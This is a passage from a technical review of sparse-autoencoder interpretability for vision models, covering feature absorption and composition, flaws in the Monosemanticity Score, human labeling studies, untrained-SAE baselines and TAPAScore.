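The sparsity rule favors a dalmatian feature that absorbs the dog direction. Suppose the dog direction is (1, 0) and the direction for what is special about dalmatians is (0, 1), so that a dalmatian produces (1, 1). Two separate features rebuild it with activations of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds it equally well with an activation of 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty or, in a TopK SAE, frees a place for another feature.

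Chanin and colleagues showed this with four made-up concepts in perpendicular directions and an SAE with four features. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one concept appeared only together with another, more general concept, the feature for the general concept did not fire when the specific one was present. So absorption can happen without superposition, even when the SAE has enough features for every concept.

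They found the same thing in a real language model. One feature seemed to respond to words that start with "S", but it was inactive on the word "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and it contained part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that part eliminated most of the feature's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs.

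Absorption is easy to miss with any of the naming methods above. The top images of the dog feature would all be dogs, and its direction would still be closest to "dog". Only measuring the label's precision on a wide range of dogs would reveal that the feature misses dalmatians. The correct description would be something like "dog, but not a dalmatian", and a real feature could have dozens of such exceptions.

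None of the vision studies discussed here measured absorption, so we don't know how common it is in image models. ImageNet would suit a test because it has many dog breeds. Researchers could train a simple classifier for "dog" on the layer's activations, look for breeds that the classifier recognizes but the main dog feature misses, and check which other features are active on those breeds.

The parent and child pairs in *CFM* suggest that absorption isn't universal in vision. In each pair, the general feature is active on at least three quarters of the patches that activate the specific one, which complete absorption would prevent. But this method misses any pair where absorption is complete, and absorption could still be partial in the pairs it finds.

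Matryoshka training may partly explain why those features survived. If the dog feature is in the first group and skips dalmatians, the SAE can't rebuild dalmatians well from the first group alone, and the loss increases. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) says the design reduces absorption. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says the design doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs, and that another training run may not produce the same general features.

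### Composition: several concepts, one feature

An SAE can also merge concepts that often appear together. In the two-neuron example, an image with a cat and a car gives (1.6, 0). If cats and cars always appeared together, the SAE could rebuild this with one feature along (1, 0), at an activation of 1.6, instead of two features at 1 each. That feature would be the same as neuron 1, the polysemantic neuron the SAE was supposed to replace.

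The best evidence for composition comes from language models. Chanin and colleagues describe how another team trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first. The second SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

In vision, some of Sharma's features look similar. One is active on the rear landing gear of the Dash 8, a propeller plane, as well as on parts of its fuselage and near its engines. The feature's top 50 patches all come from images of that aircraft. Sharma calls such features polysemantic and doesn't use the term composition. The apparent mixing could also result from the coarse grid of activations, which has only seven rows and seven columns. A single position may cover both the landing gear and part of the engine, so the feature would appear to respond to both even if it responded to only one.

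A merged feature may need "and" or "or" in its label, depending on the constant that the encoder subtracts. If the encoder subtracts 0.3, the feature along (1, 0) has an activation of 0.5 for a cat or a car alone and 1.3 for both, so "cat or car" is correct. If it subtracts 1, the feature activates only when both are present, so the label should be "cat and car". As with the ball-pit formulas, researchers might need edited images to tell the two labels apart.

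## Do sparse-autoencoder features score better than neurons?

Features usually score better than neurons on measures of how similar a unit's activating images are, but a better score doesn't show that features are easier to label correctly. The example neuron that fires on 100 cat faces and 100 car fronts scores badly on any such measure, yet the label "cat face or car front" predicts its activations perfectly. Conversely, if a dog feature doesn't fire on dalmatians, its activating images all look alike, but the label "dog" wrongly predicts that dalmatians will activate it.

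### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for the likeness of the images that activate a unit:

1. A separate image model, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors, *s*, measures how alike the two images are.
2. The unit's activations are rescaled to *a*, which runs from 0 for the lowest activation to 1 for the highest.
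3. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled activations.

MS = ∑ *aₙaₘsₙₘ* / ∑ *aₙaₘ*

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With the printed formula, a feature active on 1% of images could score at most 0.0001, so the reported scores near 1 presumably come from the version above.

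Suppose two cat faces or two car fronts have a similarity of 0.8, and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.1. A feature that fires equally on all cat faces and nothing else scores 0.8, while the cat-and-car neuron scores 0.45. If cats activate the neuron four times as strongly as cars, its score rises to 0.58 because pairs of cats then get most of the weight.

Pach and colleagues scored neurons at five points in CLIP ViT-L/14 and the features of SAEs trained on the same activations. The neurons are the coordinates of CLIP's vector for the whole image. The table gives the output-layer results for neurons and for Matryoshka SAEs with about 20 active features per image.

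| | Neurons | SAE, same size | SAE, 4 times as large | SAE, 64 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 768 | 768 | 3,072 | 49,152 |
| Average score, judged by DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Average score, judged by a smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Best score, judged by DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Worst score, judged by DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

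About 90% of the features in the same-size SAE score higher than the neurons, so the gain doesn't come only from having more units. The gain is smaller earlier in the network. In layer 11, about halfway through, the average feature scores between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on the SAE.

The paper's main table reports only the best score in each layer, which exaggerates the benefit of a large SAE. The best of 49,152 features will tend to beat the best of 768 even if the typical feature is no better. A feature active on just two nearly identical photographs also scores close to 1, and one active on two unrelated photographs scores around 0 or below. The best and worst scores move apart as the SAE grows, as we would expect if more of its features are active on only a few images.

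### Why every neuron gets the same score

The neurons' scores are suspiciously uniform. In the output layer, they average 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, even though some neurons in a network are usually much easier to describe than others.

The rescaling step probably explains this. CLIP's neurons at these points can have negative activations. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, an average image is rescaled to about 0.5, half the weight of the strongest image. Over the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, pairs that include any of the neuron's top 16 images would then carry only about 0.1% of the total weight. The score would be close to the average similarity across all pairs of images, whatever the top images showed.

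The results with the other judge fit this explanation. CLIP gives fairly high similarities to unrelated images, and with CLIP as the judge, the neurons' scores all rise to between 0.47 and 0.50.

Features don't have this problem, because a feature's activation is exactly 0 on most images and those images don't affect the score. A high score for a feature is therefore reliable, but a neuron could score 0.01 even if its top images were all koalas. A fairer comparison would keep only each neuron's strongest activations, say the top 1%, and set the rest to zero before computing the score, since most labelers look only at the strongest activations.

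### Do people see the difference?

Pach and colleagues also ran a user study, which avoids this problem because people saw only top images. For each of 1,000 questions, three people saw the 16 top images of one unit beside those of another and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority answer counted. The units came from CLIP's output layer and from SAEs trained on CLIP and SigLIP.

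The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time overall. Agreement was 56%, hardly better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and it rose steadily as the difference grew. For differences between 0.8 and 0.9, the paper gives 93.5% in the text and 100% in a table.

The score is therefore a reasonable guide to which set of top images looks more alike, at least when the difference in scores is large. The average feature in the table scores only 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the average neuron, and people agreed with the score on about two thirds of pairs with a difference that size.

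Some of the questions must have compared a neuron with a feature, since the team picked units at random from both. The share of those questions in which people preferred the feature would be the most direct human evidence on how the two compare, but the paper groups its results only by difference in score. The team plans to release the answers, so others could calculate that share.

### Raising the score with more sparsity

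Allowing fewer active features per image raises the Monosemanticity Score but makes the SAE's reconstruction less accurate. In CLIP's output layer, Pach and colleagues got an average score of 0.07 with 50 active features per image, 0.16 with 20 and 0.37 with one. The share of the variation in the layer's activations that the SAE reconstructed fell from 75% to 67% and then to 31%. An SAE with one active feature per image is close to a clustering algorithm, which puts each image in a single group. Its features score highest, but even perfect labels for all of them would leave more than two thirds of the variation undescribed.

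Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, found a way to raise the score without this cost. They start from a TopK SAE. Ordinary training places no limit on the activations it discards, so a feature can respond moderately to many images that have little to do with it. They tried two penalties, separately:

- **Penalty on discarded activations:** this pushes the activations that miss the top *k* toward zero, so that a feature responds only where it is among the strongest.
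- **Ratio penalty:** this divides the sum of an image's activations by the square root of the sum of their squares. Four activations of 0.5 give a ratio of 2, while a single activation of 1 gives a ratio of 1, so the penalty favors concentrating the activation in a few features.

Both penalties apply only to features that rank in the top *k* for at least one image in the training batch. Otherwise, the penalties could make unused features permanently inactive.

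The table shows average results on ImageNet for SAEs with 8,192 features and *k* = 32. A feature's class purity is the share of its activating images that belong to the most common class among them.

| Network | Measure | No penalty | Penalty on discarded activations | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Monosemanticity Score | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Class purity | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
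| SigLIP2 | Monosemanticity Score | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2 | Class purity | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on class labels | Monosemanticity Score | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on class labels | Class purity | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |

The SAEs reconstructed the activations as accurately as before or slightly more accurately. The improvement is large for ViT-L/16 and small for the other two networks. Jacquier and colleagues got similar results on a second dataset, Open Images, and for other values of *k*.

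Class purity is useful because it doesn't rely on another model's measure of similarity. It is also the recall of the class name as a label for the feature. Even in the best case here, the best-fitting class name covers only 38% of the images that activate the average feature. Some features may respond to something broader than a class, such as dogs in general, so low purity doesn't prove that they are polysemantic. Neither measure includes neurons, so we can use these results to compare SAEs with each other but not with the original network.

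### Predicting which new image activates a neuron

Another way to test a unit is to ask people to predict its response to new images. In a task that Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2020, participants see images that strongly activate a neuron and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues used this task in 2023 to compare nine networks, with 80 units from each, and concluded that more capable networks aren't necessarily easier to interpret.

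People can score above chance on this task without understanding the neuron. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* repeated the task for two of those networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which give almost no information about what activates it. Participants would have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still rule out the new image that resembled the ones that barely activate the neuron.

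ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 beat its own baseline by more, 27 points against 23. Comparing neurons with features on this task would also require a separate baseline for each, because the images that barely activate a feature may be easier or harder to rule out than those that barely activate a neuron.

Zimmermann and colleagues later automated the task by replacing people with a measure of how similar two images look. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports that this measure correlates with human results and that the differences between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

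### Clusters did better than an early sparse autoencoder

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to compare neurons with other directions in the same layer. Its interpretability index is the average similarity among the five images that activate a direction most. The index ignores all other images, so it avoids the problem that the Monosemanticity Score has with neurons.

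They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network processes two images, and checked it against the human choices from the 2023 study. For each question, a simple program chose the new image that was most similar to any of the nine strongly activating images. It matched people's choices best in the early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the mismatch may come from people using the images that barely activate the neuron to rule out the wrong answer, since the program didn't use those images.

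Because the match was poor in later layers, Klindt and colleagues ran their main comparison in an early layer with 256 neurons. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The index has arbitrary units, and values closer to zero are better:

- **K-means directions:** the centers of clusters of the layer's activations had an average index of −0.0159.
- **SAE features:** the best SAE averaged −0.0188.
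- **Neurons:** these scored lower than both, but the paper shows their scores only in charts.

Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference. The same directions also scored higher than neurons when the program predicted which new image would activate a unit. This held for three measures of similarity (color, LPIPS and class label), with the largest gain for color.

Clustering might not beat a newer SAE. Klindt and colleagues used an older type with an L1 penalty. When Wittenmayer and colleagues compared how consistently SAE features matched object parts, that type did far worse than later ones. K-means also has an advantage on this index because it builds each direction by averaging images that already have similar activations. But the result shows that a direction that doesn't come from an SAE can still have more uniform top images than a neuron.

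The gap between neurons and k-means directions already existed in a network with random weights, which suggests that the index partly reflects the images themselves. Training did change what the directions responded to. Color best predicted activations in the untrained network, and the class label became a much better predictor after training. The next section covers a similar check on SAEs with random weights.

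### The entropy comparison

Wittenmayer and colleagues compared neurons with features using Concept Polysemanticity Entropy, which rises with the variety of words needed to describe a unit's top images. The neurons came from the last layer of a CLIP model, and the features from the SAE the team had trained on its patch activations.

| Units | Images shown to the vision-language model | Average entropy |
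|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Whole images | 0.926 |
| Features | Whole images | 0.869 |
| Features | Only the regions where the feature is active | 0.814 |

Only the first two rows are a like-for-like comparison. Masking removes the background, so a feature that responds to sharks no longer picks up words such as "blue" and "water". That alone should lower the entropy, even if the feature is no more monosemantic. The team didn't mask the images for neurons because transformer neurons often don't activate where the thing they respond to appears in the image. This is a disadvantage of those neurons, but it is separate from polysemanticity.

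The difference of 0.057 without masks is modest. In the earlier example, a neuron whose patches all showed sharks in blue water scored 0.70, so 0.869 is closer to the neurons' 0.926 than to that neuron's score.

The SAE may not account for all of the difference either. Before training it, the team smoothed CLIP's patch activations so that patches showing similar things had similar activations. Smoothing alone could make the top images more consistent. Scoring the smoothed coordinates without an SAE would measure this effect.

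The team also asked people to rate how consistent 908 features were, based on each feature's top five images with the active regions marked. More than half of the ratings were "mostly" or "completely" consistent. The control questions used images drawn at random from different features, so the study shows that the features are much more consistent than a random mixture of images but doesn't compare them with neurons.

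### Human tests of features across six models

The main experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* also leaves out neurons. It compares SAE features across six vision transformers: two supervised models trained on class labels, and DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. The paper uses SAEs because neurons are often polysemantic, so it assumes the advantage of features over neurons without testing it. Its results can't be compared with the earlier human scores for neurons because the tasks are different.

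Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image made to activate it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in a few words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| | ViT-B, supervised | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
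|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location score (chance is 50) | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Fit of description to top images (chance is 0.19) | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

The supervised model of the same size beat the four newer models on location, fit and agreement. (The sixth model, a smaller supervised one, scored 80.3 on location.) How well people understand features therefore depends a lot on the network, so a result for one network's SAE may not hold for another's.

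People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they did worst at locating them and agreed least about what the features were. A feature's top images can evidently give people a strong impression of a single concept without giving them enough information to predict where the feature will be active.

The clicking task comes closer to testing predictions than a similarity judgment does, but it tests only part of what a label should predict. The team chose features that mattered to the model's prediction on the new image, so participants had to locate the feature's activity but never had to judge whether the feature was active at all. Someone who thought a feature responded to all dogs, when it actually skipped dalmatians, would still do well on every image in the test.

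### Do labels predict features' activations better?

None of the five studies in this section tests whether a feature's label predicts its activations better than a neuron's label does. Three compare features with neurons. Pach and colleagues and Klindt and colleagues compare them by the similarity of images, and Wittenmayer and colleagues by the variety of words. The program that Klindt and colleagues used predicted activations from example images instead of labels, and its published results are for k-means directions.

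Other relevant experiments lack a comparison with neurons. Wittenmayer and colleagues compared their features' names with random names and with names from other SAEs. Pach and colleagues set one feature at a time to a high value inside LLaVA, showed the model a blank white image and asked for a one-word description. Across 1,000 features, the average similarity between the answer and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of an ImageNet class name and an image average 0.185, and correct pairs average 0.283. The top images therefore give some information about a feature's effect on the output.

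Results from earlier sections don't settle the question either. Bouanani and colleagues averaged their correlation over classifiers and SAEs together. DUNE's subunits were easier to predict from a single concept than whole neurons, but they didn't come from an SAE.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could use the same labeler to describe a layer's neurons and the features of an SAE trained on that layer, then score both sets of labels with the simulation test that Oikarinen and Weng applied to neurons. The labels would need to be the same length for neurons and features, because adding concepts considerably raised the scores of ResNet-50's neurons. The test images would also need to be the same, and should include many that activate the units only weakly or not at all.

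## Is the improvement real, or does it come from the way labels are scored?

A score that measures whether an SAE has found meaningful features should be low for an SAE that has learned nothing. The usual check is an untrained baseline, an SAE with random weights that is scored the same way as a trained one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to several scores for vision SAEs. The Monosemanticity Score, which rates how alike a unit's activating images are, was almost the same for trained and untrained SAEs. Two scores that the paper introduced, both based on human annotations, were clearly lower for the untrained SAEs.

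### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz and colleagues start with concepts that people have already annotated and look for the features that detect them, whereas most labelers start with a unit and look for a label. Their concepts are the 312 bird attributes of the CUB dataset, such as a striped breast, and the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. They count a feature as active on an image if it has any activation above zero.

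The simplest version picks the single feature with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. But an SAE can split one concept among several features, so the team also builds groups of up to three:

1. Pick the feature that best fits the images showing the concept.
2. Set aside the images that this feature covers, and pick the feature that best fits the rest.
3. Stop at three features, or earlier if the new feature doesn't raise the group's F1.

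The group counts as active when any of its features is active. The team recommends picking features by F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. An invented example with 100 cat images shows why.

| Feature responds to | Cat images that activate it | Other images that activate it | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabbies | 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Other cats | 40 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
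| Animals with whiskers | 100 | 80 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

A search that scores features by F1 picks the whiskers feature first. That feature already covers every cat, so the search ends with an F1 of 0.71. A search that uses F0.5 picks the tabby feature and then the feature for other cats. Together, these two are active on 90 cats and 10 other images, which gives an F1 of 0.9.

This calculation uses the feature to predict the concept, so precision and recall are swapped compared with scoring a label. The tabby feature detects cats with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. When "cat" is scored as a label for that feature, its recall is 1, because it covers every image that activates the feature, and its precision is 0.5, because the feature is inactive for half of the cats. A concept can therefore match a group well even if its name is too broad to be a good label for each member, as "cat" is for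 the tabby feature.

The matching score is the average F1 over all concepts, and it can leave out most of an SAE's features. COCO has 80 objects, each matched to at most three features, so at most 240 of the SAE's 4,096 features are matched. The SAE could score well even if the other 3,856 had no accurate label. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features respond to backgrounds or simple visual patterns.

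### Changing one thing in the picture

A feature can match a concept because it responds to something that often appears with that concept. The images that most activated the feature matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one of them showed no ball. To test whether the feature responds to the ball or to other signs of tennis, researchers need two images that differ only in whether a ball is present.

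Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with Flux2, an image editor. For synCUB, they changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and kept its pose and background. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 pairs remained, covering 43 attributes. For synCOCO, they removed one kind of object from a scene, and 2,534 of the 9,000 pairs were usable. A blind recheck rejected about one in ten of the synCUB pairs that the classifier had passed, so the synCUB pairs still contain mistakes.

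The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures how the matched groups respond to the edit:

TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Each Δ is an average over image pairs. A pair contributes 1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if it switches the group off, and 0 if nothing changes. When an edit changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted, the "spotted" group should switch on and the "solid" group should switch off, so a perfect score on synCUB is 2. A perfect score on synCOCO is 1 because its edits only remove things.

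This tests cause better than matching does, but it can miss a second meaning. Suppose a feature responds to umbrellas and cars, and is matched to "umbrella". Removing the umbrella from a picture without cars switches the feature off, just as it would for a feature that responds only to umbrellas. The matching score, however, would fall because the feature also responds to cars.

The team also checked groups matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed. These groups switched on or off in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, though 21% is fairly high for unintended changes. Faulty edits may account for some of them.

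### Which scores fall without training

The SAEs in the study had between 128 and 4,096 features and worked on CLIP's or DINOv2's vector for the whole image. The team ran the check on CLIP, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. In both controls, the matching score dropped clearly and TAPAScore dropped to near zero.

The Monosemanticity Score hardly changed, even when activations were random and the images that activate a feature were therefore unrelated. The expected score for random activations is the average similarity between pairs of images in the dataset, so the trained features' average score can't have been much higher.

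The failure may not be general. Every CUB image shows a bird, so even two random images look fairly alike. On ImageNet, which is more varied, Pach and colleagues' output-layer features scored well above what random pairs would probably get. But COCO is varied too, and the score hardly changed there either. Klotz and colleagues add that averaging the score over all features to rate a whole SAE goes beyond the score's original purpose.

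These experiments show that training gives an SAE features that follow annotated concepts. They don't show that features do so better than neurons, because neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes scores for the encoder's own neurons. The closest comparison is with linear probes, classifiers that learn to predict each concept from the whole original vector. The probes did much better than the groups of features, so the vectors contain more information about these concepts than a few features recover. But a probe combines all the neurons and learns from the annotations, so its performance is little evidence of how well any single neuron follows a concept.

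*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* gives another reason to doubt that a high Monosemanticity Score means accurate labels. It compares the score with simulation for three types of SAE, three image networks and three datasets. The matching-pursuit SAE, which picks its active features one at a time, had the lowest Monosemanticity Score in all nine combinations of network and dataset, yet its labels predicted activations best in six of them. The simulation test used five top images and five random ones per feature, which tends to favor broad labels, so its ranking isn't fully reliable either. The test did pass a control in one setup, where shuffling the image captions that the language model worked from cut the average correlation from 0.35 to −0.01.

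### More features, more chance matches

A larger dictionary gives every concept more chances to find a match by luck. If a random feature has probability *p* of matching a concept well enough, the probability that at least one of *M* independent features does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ

With *p* = 0.001, this probability is 12% for 128 features and 98% for 4,096. In line with this, Klotz and colleagues found that the untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily with the SAE's size, on both datasets and with both networks.

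They correct for this by subtracting the untrained SAE's score at the same size. This is sensible but can overcorrect. Suppose a trained SAE has a real cat feature with an F1 of 0.6 at both sizes, while the untrained SAE's best chance match rises from 0.2 at the smaller size to 0.3 at the larger. The corrected score falls from 0.4 to 0.3, though the cat feature is just as good. A fall in the corrected score therefore doesn't prove that larger dictionaries have worse features.

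TAPAScore doesn't need this correction because the untrained SAE scores near zero on it. The table compares the two scores for CLIP on the bird images.

| SAE type | Corrected matching score as the dictionary grows | TAPAScore as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the matching score |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score |
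| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | Stays roughly level for groups |

The TopK result is the clearest warning against choosing the dictionary size by matching alone, because doing so would pick an SAE whose features respond poorly when the attribute itself changes.

One possible reason is that each feature in a large TopK dictionary is active on few images. With 32 active features per image, the average feature is active on 25% of images when there are 128 features and on 0.8% when there are 4,096. A feature active that rarely might respond to a single species. If all birds of that species have spotted breasts, the feature helps to match the label "spotted breast", but it may stay active when an editor paints the breast a solid color.

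On COCO, TAPAScore also fell at large dictionary sizes for every SAE type except Matryoshka, whose scores were lower overall. The declines were mostly milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but they trained each SAE only on CUB or COCO. On CUB, the reconstruction error of two types grew with dictionary size, which is a sign of overfitting. The best size for an SAE trained on millions of varied images could be much larger.

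### Sparsity alone can make units look specific

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compares neurons, trained features and partly random features on the same test. The network is AlphaEarth, which turns a year of satellite images into 64 numbers for each ten-meter square of land. Each number is treated as a neuron. The partly random features, which serve as the control, come from an SAE whose decoder stays at random values while its encoder is trained. This makes them a stronger baseline than features from an SAE with no training.

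The team counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each unit could detect. A typical neuron detected 12. The Matryoshka SAE's large apparent gain in monosemanticity also appeared with the random decoder. In the trained SAE, 88% of features detected at most one group, compared with 89% with the random decoder.

The explanation is in the threshold. A unit counts as detecting a concept if its AUROC is at least 0.65. For a feature that is zero almost everywhere outside the concept, the AUROC is about

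0.5 + *h* / 2

where *h* is the share of the concept's pixels on which the feature is active. The feature must therefore be active on at least 30% of them. The average feature is active on only 1.6% of all pixels, so most features detect nothing. Of the trained features, 80% matched no group and only 8% matched exactly one. A count of "at most one" treats both as successes.

The best-matched features were more specific than the best-matched neurons but worse detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.75 against 0.84. With 16 active features, the trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 22% for the random decoder. So the gain in specificity came from sparsity, and training greatly improved reconstruction, which the count of concepts doesn't measure. The result may not carry over to an ordinary image classifier, because satellite pixels are very different from photographs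 of objects.

Language-model researchers have found much the same. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. One version still left room for some learning, because the feature directions could move until their cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights could get scores surprisingly close to those for a trained model.

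Good reconstruction doesn't prove that features are meaningful either. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known directions into artificial data, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### Rare features are easier to describe

Sparsity also affects how much of a unit's behavior a labeler sees. A labeler who looks at the top 15 images sees every activating image for a feature that is active on only 15 images in the probe dataset, but only 0.3% of them for a neuron active on 5,000. The two labels could fit their top images equally well and still differ greatly in quality, because the neuron's label might be wrong for most of the other 4,985.

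This is partly a real advantage for the feature, since a unit that responds to fewer things needs a shorter description. But rare features are hard to test. If a feature is active on 15 of 50,000 images, we should expect it to be active on only three of 10,000 new ones. Its score then depends on those three photographs, and one odd photograph could change whether we judge the label correct.

A fairer test would compare neurons and features that are active about equally often. If that isn't possible, researchers can sample test images from the whole activation range and report scores separately for units that are often active and units that are rarely active. PRISM samples across a range too, but only within the top 1%.

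### Comparing descriptions of equal length

Feature labels also leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was 27% of the variation in the layer's activations for Wittenmayer and colleagues' SAE. If the labels predicted half of the variation that the features reconstruct, they would account for only about 37% of the layer's total variation. Neuron labels don't have this gap, because the neurons' activations are the layer's activations.

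An SAE also has many more units to label than the layer has neurons, so the two sets of labels usually differ in the total number of concepts they contain. For example, labeling 512 neurons with ten concepts each takes 5,120 concepts, while labeling 4,096 SAE features with one concept each takes 4,096. The SAE's set is shorter even though it has eight times as many labels. The two sets would be the same length if each neuron had eight concepts.

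The comparison reverses for larger dictionaries. Pach and colleagues' largest SAE has 49,152 features for 768 neurons. Labeling each feature with one concept would use as many concepts as describing each neuron with 64, so it would be unsurprising if the feature labels predicted more than single-phrase neuron labels do.

A fair comparison would fix the total number of concepts and use the same vocabulary to describe neurons and SAE features. For neurons, researchers would predict each neuron's activations from its description. For features, they would predict the feature activations from the labels, run those predictions through the decoder and compare the result with the layer's real activations. This would penalize the SAE for its reconstruction error.

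The comparison would still favor features because it counts only words and leaves out the decoder, which contains about two million numbers for 4,096 features and 512 neurons. On the other hand, someone explaining a single image has to read only the labels of the features active on it, perhaps 20, while most of the 512 neurons may be active at once. Total length matters for describing a whole layer, and length per image matters for explaining one prediction.

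None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison. Benson and colleagues come closest, since they compare reconstructions that use equal numbers of active units, but they don't match the length of the descriptions.

### A score that needs no outside model

The Monosemanticity Score depends on the image model used to measure similarity. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that random pairs of images had an average similarity of 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 (another vision-language model), and 0.07 with DINOv3. Monosemanticity Scores were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

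Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, compares images by the features they activate. A feature is active on an image if its activation exceeds its average in training. The similarity of two images is the number of active features they share, divided by the number active on at least one of them. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it.

Suppose every image has ten active features. Two cat images that share six have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43, and a cat image and a car image that share only the feature under test have a similarity of 1/19, or 0.05. A feature that responds only to cats would score 0.43, while one that responds equally to cats and cars would score about 0.24.

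Comparing the score across SAEs is harder, because its minimum depends on how many features are active. Any two images that activate a feature share at least that feature, so with *K* active features per image, the score can't fall below 1 / (2*K* − 1). This is 0.05 for *K* = 10 and 0.008 for *K* = 64. With *K* = 1, every feature gets a perfect score, even one that responds to cats, cars and lipstick. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for TopK SAEs with *K* = 10 than for those with more active features, and some of that difference may come from the higher minimum.

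They also tested whether the score is related to how features work in practice. For each of 18 SAEs per network, they trained a classifier on the features, removed the features most important to a class and measured the loss of accuracy on that class. With one feature removed, the correlation between score and loss for CLIP was 0.78 with the new score and 0.72 with the older Monosemanticity Score. For DINOv3 and BLIP2, the correlation was slightly higher with the older score. SAEs with a small *K* tended to have both higher scores and larger losses, so *K* may account for part of the correlation.

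This score doesn't depend on outside models, but it still needs an untrained baseline. A random SAE also tends to activate the same features for similar images, so it might score well too.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Many labelers look at the patches where a feature is most active. In a vision transformer this can be the wrong place to look, because attention moves information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature that was most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced the activation back through the network to pills spilled elsewhere in the picture. A labeler that crops images to the active region would see only the floor.

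Causal Feature Explanation estimates how much each patch of the input contributed to a feature's activation. In a test of these estimates, adding patches of the original image to a blank one in order of estimated contribution restored the activation much faster than adding the most active patches first. Mostly blank images are unlike anything in the network's training, but both orderings share this disadvantage.

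The problem is uncommon in early layers and more common in later ones. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer and compared the most active patches with the estimated causes. The patches and causes were in different places for about 14% of features in layer 22, the worst case. They acknowledge that the inspection was subjective, and people may disagree about what counts as "different".

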